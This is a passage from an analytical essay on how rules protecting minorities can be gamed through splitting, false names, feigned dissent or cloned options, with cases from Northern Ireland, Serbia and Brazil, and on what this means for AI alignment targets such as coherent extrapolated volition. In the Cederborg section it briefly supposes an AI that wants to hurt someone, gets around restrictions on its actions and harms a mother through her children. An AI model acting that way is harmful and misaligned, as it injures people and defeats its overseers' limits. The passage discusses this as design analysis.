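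The 2017 election left the DUP with 28 of 90 seats, two short of the threshold. *Petition of Concern Mechanism* (Lewis, 2022), a statement by the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, reported that members had not used petitions since devolved government returned in January 2020. The loss of seats may explain this just as well as any change of attitude.

The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* then tightened the rules by requiring signatures from at least two parties and a 14-day consideration period after a petition. The reforms were also meant to exempt motions with no legal or procedural effect. In January 2026, the SDLP complained in *O'Toole* that the Assembly had still not adopted the necessary standing orders and had accepted a petition against a non-binding motion. The Assembly's Committee on Procedures has put forward four new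 standing orders, which need cross-community approval (Northern Ireland Assembly, *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*).

The two-party requirement gives limited protection because both parties can come from the same community. When the DUP opposed raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, four Ulster Unionist signatures completed its petition, according to Head Topics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*.

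### Minority parties in Serbia

In Serbia, the eligibility criterion applies to parties. The country elects its 250 members of parliament from national lists, in proportion to votes. In 2012, a list needed 5% of the vote to win any seats, but lists representing national minorities were exempt and needed only about 0.4%, one seat's share of the vote.

None of the Above was a Serbian protest party for voters who disliked all the others. It had registered as a party of the Vlach minority, so it needed only 1,000 founding signatures instead of 10,000. In the May 2012 election, it received about 23,000 votes, or 0.6%, and won a seat. Without minority status, it would have needed about eight times as many votes. Serbia relied on the party's registration as evidence of its minority status, but the founders had supplied that claim themselves, so the test was little stronger than self-declaration.

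Serbia responded by changing both the benefits of minority status and the test for it. In 2020, it lowered the general threshold to 3%, which reduced the advantage of being exempt, but it also gave minority lists a 35% bonus in the formula that allocates seats. A 2022 law allows the electoral commission to refuse minority status if the circumstances clearly show an intention to evade the law. The commission may ask the minority's national council for its opinion. These powers make it easier to reject a list like None of the Above, but they also give parliamentary parties, which nominate most of the commission's members, influence over which small rivals qualify.

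### Racial quotas in Brazil

In Brazil, people declare their own race, and others then check the declaration. Under a 2012 law, federal universities reserve half their places for students from public schools. Within that half, a share is reserved for applicants who declare themselves black, brown or indigenous, in proportion to these groups' share of the state's population. A 2014 law reserved 20% of posts in federal civil-service competitions for black and brown candidates.

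Some people with no plausible claim applied under the quotas. In 2016, for example, the Federal University of Pelotas expelled 24 medical students after investigating their declarations. In 2017, the Supreme Court accepted that panels could check civil service candidates, provided they respected the candidates' dignity and right to a defence.

Brazil's 2018 federal rules set up panels of five people, who judge only whether a candidate looks black or brown. Ancestry and old documents don't count. The reasoning is that discrimination there depends mainly on appearance, so a candidate who looks white does not face it, even with a black grandparent. If the panel has reasonable doubt, the candidate's own declaration prevails, and a rejected candidate can appeal to three people who were not on the first panel.

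Judging appearance also leads to mistakes. In 2007, when the University of Brasília still assessed applicants from photographs, it accepted one of two identical twins as black and rejected the other.

The number of rejections doesn't show how common fraud is, because some rejected applicants sincerely hold an identity that the panel doesn't recognise. There is also no agreed right answer to use in counting a panel's mistakes. To see how the two kinds of error interact, suppose a panel catches 80% of impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine applicants.

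| Impostors among 1,000 applicants | Impostors rejected | Genuine applicants rejected | Genuine applicants as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |

If the panel deters most impostors from applying, it serves its purpose, but most of the people it still rejects are genuine members of the minority. Scrapping it because of these wrongful rejections could lead impostors to apply again.

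### How much would reading minds help?

A system that could inspect minds would remove some of these errors. It would reveal that the five members of A had agreed to vouch for one another, and whether None of the Above's founders had any interest in representing Vlachs. It would also give identical twins the same answer on the same evidence. Fraud rates under human decision-makers are therefore weak evidence of how often people could deceive such a system.

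It would have made less difference in Northern Ireland, where the members announced their motives. The dispute was about whether those motives should matter, so more accurate information about them would not have resolved it.

The Brazilian test raises a further difficulty because it depends on how other people see the applicant. An AI could read those people's minds as well, but the same person may look black in one city and white in another. The designer would still have to choose which observers count and how many must agree, which is the same choice as setting a quota for endorsements.

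Disputes over how to define a minority carry over more directly to coherent extrapolated volition. It would identify people's wishes accurately, but somebody would still have to define any minority it protected, and a majority might be able to change that definition. An AI that applied the Assembly's rule of 6 November 2001 without error would have counted the three Alliance members as unionists, because the rule required only a letter.

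## Protection rules that resist manipulation

Free entry to groups, as in the Northern Ireland Assembly, is one of three conditions that together make a protection rule vulnerable to splitting:

1. Small groups receive more per head than large ones.
2. The rule reads each group's size from the groups as they now stand.
3. People can form groups freely.

If all three hold, some group gains by splitting. Suppose a group of 5 has more weight per head than a group of 50. The 50 can register as ten groups of 5, which gives each member the higher weight.

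A similar argument applies to vetoes. If a veto takes more than one objection but less than unanimous opposition, a side that falls slightly short can make up the difference when people can freely add false names or copies.

Both arguments are valid, so a rule that resists these manipulations must make at least one of the premises false.

### Equal power to block

The most direct remedy is to stop giving small groups more per person. If every person has the same entitlement, relabelling groups has no effect. This works for dividing money. But when 100 people make a single decision, equal votes usually mean majority rule, and the 12 members of group C may get nothing.

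In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed dividing the power to block options equally, instead of the power to choose one. Under his proportional veto, a group of t voters out of n can block

⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

of the m options, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 voters and 10 options, 30 voters can block ⌈3⌉ − 1 = 2 options. In the running example, A can block 6 options, and B and C can block 1 each. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) states the principle simply: a given share of the voters should be able to veto the same share of the candidates.

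A group can block an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and the group has at least one veto for each option outside that set, including the one it wants to block. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one option.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example in which 60 people rank three options in the order a, b, c, and 40 rank them b, c, a. A majority vote elects a, the worst option for the 40. Under the proportional veto, each side can block one option. The 60 block c and the 40 block a, which leaves b. Whether b is a better outcome than a depends on the decision. If the options are presidents, 60% of the public would constantly obstruct b. If they are meeting times, most people could attend at b, but the hall would be half empty at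 a.

Members of a group have to agree on which options are better, or their vetoes could block every option. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives an example in which one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Each blocks their own last choice. Both also prefer something to b, so together they could block b as well, leaving no options.

The core often contains several options, so another rule must choose among them. Ianovski and Kondratev propose veto by consumption. Every option starts with the same capacity, and each voter steadily uses up the capacity of their least favourite remaining option. The last option to run out wins. In their example, c runs out first, then a, so b wins.

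The proportional veto resists splitting and merging because it applies to every possible set of voters, whether or not they have registered as a group. Voters can still manipulate it by lying about their preferences. Suppose two voters choose among a, b and c. Voter 1 prefers a to b, voter 2 prefers b to a, and both like c least. Each can block one option. If both are honest, they block c, and a and b remain. If voter 1 claims to like b least, voter 1 blocks b while voter 2 still blocks c, so a wins. If both lie this way, they block a and b, and c wins.

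Ianovski and Kondratev show that a voter who knows everyone else's ranking, and judges the result by the worst option left in the core, can quickly find a lie that improves the result if one exists. They are more optimistic about older procedures in which voters take turns striking out options. Honesty may not be the best strategy there either, but equally sophisticated voters can be expected to reach the same result as honest ones.

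### Adding voters or options

The formula depends on the number of voters, so adding voters can create or remove vetoes. In another example from Ianovski and Kondratev, four voters choose among five options. Each voter alone can block one option, and only one option survives. When a fifth voter joins, no voter alone can block an option, and four options survive.

False names have the same effect. With 100 voters and 10 options, a lone objector needs 11 false names to block one option, because 12 of 111 votes is just over a tenth. Opponents of a group of 30 can also reduce its vetoes from two to one by adding 50 false names. The proportional veto therefore needs a secure list of voters. If new persons also shared their creator's vote, as they would under inherited shares, creating them would not change anyone's veto.

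Adding options can be even more effective. In the example with 60 and 40 voters, suppose the majority nominates a2, a slightly worse version of a that everyone ranks just below it. With four options, the 40 still have one veto, which is enough to block a2 but not a. The 60 now have two vetoes and use them to block b and c. Adding this one clone changes the winner from b to a, although nobody votes twice or lies about their ranking.

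If 1% of people were spoilants, a proportional veto would let them block slightly less than 1% of the options, rather than demand almost everything. If 51% of people mildly wanted to hurt the other 49%, the 49% could block almost half of the options. But if most of the options were variations on a single harm, the 49% would run out of vetoes before they had blocked them all. This would be a serious weakness in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because an AI could invent endless variations.

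Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, address this by giving options different weights. They want to choose a statement that people with opposing political views can accept, from the practically unlimited number a language model could write. Each statement's weight is the probability that the model would produce it. A group with a share t of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some other set whose total weight exceeds 1 − t plus a small allowance for error.

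Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time. Any group with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult if its members prefer the neutral summaries. Chooi and colleagues contrast this with the Schulze rule, which is used to select statements in the Habermas machine, an earlier system for finding common ground. The Schulze rule treats interchangeable statements like a single option, so if a slight majority preferred the insult, it would win even against 99 neutral summaries.

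Under this approach, participants can't change the weights by submitting copies, but whoever trains or prompts the model can still change them. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the weights broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other options, picking voters at random and having the model write from each one's perspective. Increasing a statement's weight would then require more voters, so the method would be only as secure as the electoral roll.

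An experiment tested the idea on simulated people with different backgrounds. Each voting rule was given 20 of 100 voters and 20 of 100 statements, then scored by the smallest allowance for error at which no group could block the winner. On abortion, the average was 0.0008 for veto by consumption, 0.0108 for the Schulze rule and 0.0865 for choosing the statement with the most first places, which was worse than the 0.0609 for a random statement. The simulated voters did not try to manipulate the result, so the experiment is evidence that veto by consumption protects minorities, but not that it resists gaming.

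*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the proportional veto to committees, where groups may partly veto sets of candidates. In all these versions, very small groups get little protection. For example, with 100 voters and 10 options, a group of 10 can't block any of them.

### Fixing groups at an earlier date

A designer who wants to keep extra weight for small groups could instead measure their size on a fixed date. Groups that split later would still share their original entitlement. A fixed list of people would also stop anyone from gaining influence by later creating copies or having children.

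The date ends the manipulation, but if the designer announces it in advance, people will race to split before it, and those who organise fastest will keep their gains. In the running example, suppose only the first 19 people leave A in time. They keep 28.5 units permanently, while the 51 people still in A are stuck with 0.52 each. Without the date, those 51 could have split too and recovered most of their loss.

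Using a date before the announcement prevents this race because people can't respond to a rule they have never heard of. They may still guess that one is coming, though. Each of the 19 gains about 0.71 units by leaving A, so if they think there is a 5% chance that a future rule will protect small groups that already exist, splitting in advance is worth about 0.036 units to each. Registering a new association might cost less than that.

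A past date also gives power to whoever chooses it. If group sizes have changed, a faction can propose a year in which it was small. Old records may also miss the people who most need protection, because persecuted minorities often have good reason to hide from a census.

The main drawback is that minorities that form later, such as a new religion or people who become a minority because a border moves, would get no protection. Old entitlements also become less appropriate as populations change. Suppose that C grows from 12 members to 36 while A shrinks from 70 to 35, and each group keeps its original total of units. Each member of C then receives 0.5 units and each member of A about 1.57, so a rule meant to protect C now favours A.

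Regular updates would correct this, but each update would start a new race to split. Measuring groups as they were 20 years ago would make splitting less attractive. If the division happens every year and people discount future income by 5% a year, a gain that starts in 20 years is worth about 38% of the same gain starting now. But genuine new minorities would also have to wait 20 years, and the delay would not deter someone who cared equally about all future years. Such people could be common among those most motivated to manipulate the rule under CEV, where influence over the distant future is at stake.

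### Checks, credentials and fees

The remaining premise is that people can freely create groups and identities. Organisers can make this harder in several ways, but Conitzer and Yokoo describe the limits of some common ones. Users are reluctant to provide a social security number. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, stops automatic registration but not someone who opens several accounts by hand. Limiting the number of accounts per internet address also affects the many people who share one. Researchers have tried to design memory tests that a person could pass only once, but Conitzer and Yokoo considered the results far too unreliable for practical use.

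Personhood credentials are a newer proposal. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single digital credential. They can then prove that they hold a valid credential without revealing who they are. A website can recognise a credential it has already seen, but it can't link a person's activity across sites. This would avoid a drawback of the identity checks discussed earlier, which could force objectors to reveal themselves to a hostile majority.

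The limit of one credential per person may fail if there are several issuers. Suppose that 4 out of 100 people object to a proposal and each gets a credential from three issuers, while everyone else has one. The objectors then cast 12 of 108 votes, or 11%, which is enough to block the proposal if a veto requires 10%. A single issuer would prevent this, but could take away someone's vote by refusing them a credential. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and an issuer would have to decide whether a copied mind is a new person.

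Even perfect credentials wouldn't prevent splitting, since the 19 people who leave A are all real. In the running example, no fee for registering a group would deter them without also deterring B and C. A flat fee would have to exceed the 19's combined gain from leaving, about 13.6 units, but compared with the proportional rule, protection is worth only 9 units to B and 6 to C. A fee per member would have to exceed 0.71 units, but members of B and C gain only 0.5 units each.

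### Allowing for a known share of false names

A rule can allow for some false names instead of trying to remove them all. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, assume that identity checks have kept the share of false names, or sybils, below a known limit. Their approach gives special treatment to the status quo and is meant to be both "safe", meaning that false names can't bring about a change that genuine voters oppose, and "live", meaning that genuine voters can still bring about a change that false names oppose.

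For a choice between the status quo and one proposal, the necessary majority is easy to derive. Let s be the share of votes cast under false names. In the worst case, they all support the proposal. A majority of genuine voters is certain to support it only if it receives more than

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

of all votes. If 10% of the votes are false, the proposal needs more than 55%. In the worst case for liveness, all the false names support the status quo, so a proposal can get at most 1 − s of the votes. This exceeds (1 + s)/2 only if s is less than a third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) gives the same limit.

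Low turnout makes false names more dangerous. If 100 registered voters include 10 false names, and all 10 vote but only 30 of the 90 genuine voters do, a quarter of the votes are false. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) compensate by adding imaginary votes for the status quo. In one of their examples, three genuine voters all prefer the status quo, but only one votes, and two false names support a change. Adding two imaginary votes keeps the status quo by three votes to two. Meir and colleagues prove that, when nothing is assumed about which genuine voters take part, no other method offers a better trade-off between safety (preventing false names from forcing a change) and liveness (letting genuine voters make one).

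Shahaf and colleagues avoid the earlier impossibility results about false names by aiming only to prevent false names from forcing through a change that most genuine voters reject. People may still gain by voting twice.

How much this protection helps a minority depends on whether that minority benefits from the status quo. If 10 of 100 votes are false and all 10 oppose a change, 35 of the 90 genuine voters are enough to stop it. That could protect a minority's existing school, but it could also prevent a minority from gaining the right to open one. Yudkowsky's preference for a process that is more sensitive to "no" similarly favors the status quo.

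### Discounts for people who act alike

A system that can't identify false names directly could look for accounts that behave too similarly. The best-known proposal concerns quadratic funding, a method of subsidising projects that benefit many people. If donors give a project c₁, c₂ and so on, it receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

A project with 100 donors who give $1 each receives $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. One donor who gives $100 attracts no subsidy, so that donor has a strong reason to split the donation among 100 false names. Collusion between real people is also profitable. If two people put a large enough sum into a fake project and later take the money back, they can collect nearly all of a fixed subsidy fund.

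In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a discount for each pair of donors. In the original formula, donors i and j add 2√(cᵢcⱼ) to a project's subsidy. Buterin multiplies this by

M/(M + T),

where M is a constant and T adds up √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects to which both donors contribute. The more they support the same projects, the less subsidy they generate together. No pair can extract more than 2M, so k colluders can extract at most k(k − 1)M. This limits the damage from false names but doesn't prevent it. If M is $10, 100 names could still extract up to $99,000.

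The discount also affects sincere people with shared interests. Suppose that M is $10 and ten people each give $10 to a project.

| The ten donors | Original subsidy | Subsidy after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| They share no other projects | $900 | $450 |
| They each also give $10 to the same nine other projects | $900 | $82 |

The donors in the second row could be members of a small language community who support the same school, newspaper and theatre. A commenter on Buterin's post raised a similar objection about environmentalists who fund every climate project. Buterin conceded that his formula discriminates more against genuinely strong preferences than the original. But he saw this partly as an advantage, because close-knit groups can already use social pressure or taxes to fund what they need, and cooperation between groups is harder to achieve.

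That answer works well for a rich and organised group. It is less convincing for a poor minority, which may cooperate closely and still be unable to afford a school. Members of a large group can also find many different partners for their projects, while members of a small one repeatedly work with the same people. Cheats can avoid the discount more easily than sincere minorities can. Another commenter pointed out that two conspirators can each persuade outsiders to support a different fake project and never donate to the same one. Sincere members of a minority have no reason to hide their connections, so the discount would apply to them in full.

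*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), the original design for quadratic funding, calls collusion perhaps the greatest challenge for the method, because it is hard to deter collusion while encouraging communities to form. It recommends auditing relatively small groups that make large contributions and receive large subsidies, a description that would also fit a devoted minority.

But undiscounted funding can also harm small groups. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) studied Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that used quadratic funding. In their theoretical example, two people benefit from one project and a third benefits from another. If the third person has enough friends who donate out of goodwill, nearly the whole subsidy goes to the second project, although it helps fewer people. Six of the eight volunteer organisers they interviewed said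 that Gitcoin's system rewarded the most popular projects too much.

Miller and colleagues designed a replacement that takes connections between donors into account. In about a year and a half, organisers used it in 89% of Gitcoin's funding rounds and distributed just over $4 million. This suggests that organisers found it useful, but doesn't show how it affected small, close-knit groups. Discounting coordinated support helps whichever side is less coordinated, so it hurts minorities that are more cohesive than the majority.

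### Personal vetoes

A personal veto escapes both arguments, because it depends neither on group size nor on a threshold above one objection.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg states this as a condition on an AI's goals: each person must have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He applies it to what the AI wants because he expects that a clever AI that wanted to hurt someone would find a way around restrictions on its actions. He considers the condition necessary but not sufficient for safety.

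His example is Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to stay that way. Billions of other people want the AI to change him, everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody cares about autonomy as such. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, while one that met the condition would leave him alone. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* concludes that no AI can both meet the condition and simply carry out the will of a group. That rules out versions of CEV in which the combined will of humanity decides everything.

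The veto's scope has to be limited. If it covered anything that affects a person, it would block every option, including inaction, for the same reason that no option satisfied both the fanatic and the heretic. The harder task is to decide which matters concern a person in the sense that justifies a veto.

If people could decide this for themselves, the landowner who can't bear to see the neighbouring town receive anything could veto all help for it. Cederborg's condition prevents that veto because the landowner's preference is about the townspeople, who can reject it. But the landowner could rephrase his wish as a preference about himself, such as "I want to live in a region without a thriving town." The AI would then need to look past the wording and work out whom it would have to affect to satisfy the wish.

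A narrow definition that covers only a person's body and mind would stop the landowner, but it would leave other people exposed. As Cederborg points out, an AI could hurt someone through whatever they care about. It could torment a mother's children without touching her. The children could use their own vetoes, but a forest or a holy site has none. A definition that included everything a person loves would protect the mother, but it would also cover the landowner again, since he may sincerely love his empty valley.

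### Sen's paradox and holding out for payment

Even when everyone agrees on the scope, personal vetoes can conflict with unanimous wishes. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in 1970 with an example about a prude, another man and one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

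Suppose that each may decide whether he himself reads the book if the alternative is that nobody does.

1. The prude prefers nobody to read it rather than read it himself, so "nobody" beats "the prude".
2. The other man would rather read it than leave it unread, so "the other man" beats "nobody".
3. Both would rather the prude read it than the other man, so "the prude" beats "the other man".

Sen showed that no rule can accept all possible preferences, respect unanimous wishes and let at least two people each decide between some pair of outcomes. For some preferences, meeting all these requirements would make every outcome lose to another one.

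Cederborg's condition resolves the example by giving up unanimity. The prude's wish to keep the novel from the other man doesn't count, because it concerns someone who doesn't approve of it. The other man then reads the book, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. This seems acceptable when the unanimous wish comes from meddling. But the two men might sign a contract under which the prude reads the book, and the rule would have to specify whether people may trade their vetoes.

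If protected people may sell their consent, some will hold out for payment. Suppose a railway would benefit 99 people by 1 unit each and cost one homeowner on the route 2 units. Any payment to her between 2 and 99 units would leave nobody worse off, but she could refuse any offer below 90. If ten people own houses on the route and would each lose 2 units, the total cost is 20 and the other 90 people still gain 90. But if each owner demands 12 units, the total of 120 exceeds that gain and nobody builds the railway.

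People who expected such payments could buy houses along the route, or register several relatives as owners so that more people had to agree. Someone could also create new minds and run them on computers that a project needed to move. Each new mind could obstruct the project, even though the new minds couldn't outvote anyone.

Banning payment would remove this motive, but it would also prevent fair deals in which the owner would gladly move for 10 units. A court or an AI could instead estimate the owner's loss and let the project go ahead if she received that amount. Governments usually acquire land for railways this way. This ends the hold-up by replacing the veto with a right to compensation, but compensation would be a poor substitute if the project were to rewrite Dave's personality. A designer could use compensation for property and keep the veto for minds and bodies, where people also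 have less opportunity to profit from a veto.

Holding out is less dangerous than the leverage of spoilers, because a person with a veto over their own affairs can refuse an improvement but can't threaten anyone with a catastrophe. In the railway example, the worst the owner can do is leave everyone where they started.

### How the rules compare

In the table, P means a theorem, a direct derivation or a worked counterexample settles the point, and A means the support is an informal argument. "Limits" means the manipulation still works but has a bounded effect. A dash means the manipulation doesn't arise under the rule.

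| Rule | Splitting | Merging | Feigned dissent | False names | New persons | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight for small groups, with no minimum size | Fails (P) | Resists (P) | – | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | Equal weight for each person |
| The same, with personhood credentials | Fails (P) | Resists (P) | – | Limits (A) | Fails (A) | People who can't get a credential |
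| The same, with sizes and persons fixed at a date before the announcement | Resists (A) | Resists (A) | – | Resists (A) | Resists (A) | Minorities and persons that appear later |
| Proportional shares | Resists (P) | Resists (P) | – | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | Any advantage for being few |
| Proportional shares that new persons inherit | Resists (P) | Resists (P) | – | Resists if origins are known (A) | Resists if origins are known (A) | Equal shares for created persons |
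| Proportional veto | Resists (P) | Resists (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | Fails (P) | Protection for very small groups, and security against added options |
| Conitzer's lottery between two options | Resists (P) | Resists (P) | Resists (P) | Resists (P) | Resists (P) | Any influence for greater numbers |
| Supermajority for changing the status quo, with one proposal | Resists (P) | Resists (P) | Resists (P) | Limits (P) | Fails (A) | Easy reform, including reforms that minorities need |
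| Quadratic funding with pairwise discounts | Resists (P) | Resists (P) | Fails (A) | Limits (P) | Limits (P) | Full support for close-knit groups |
| Personal veto | Resists (A) | Resists (A) | Fails through holding out (A) | Resists (A) | Limits (A) | Some outcomes that everyone prefers (P) |
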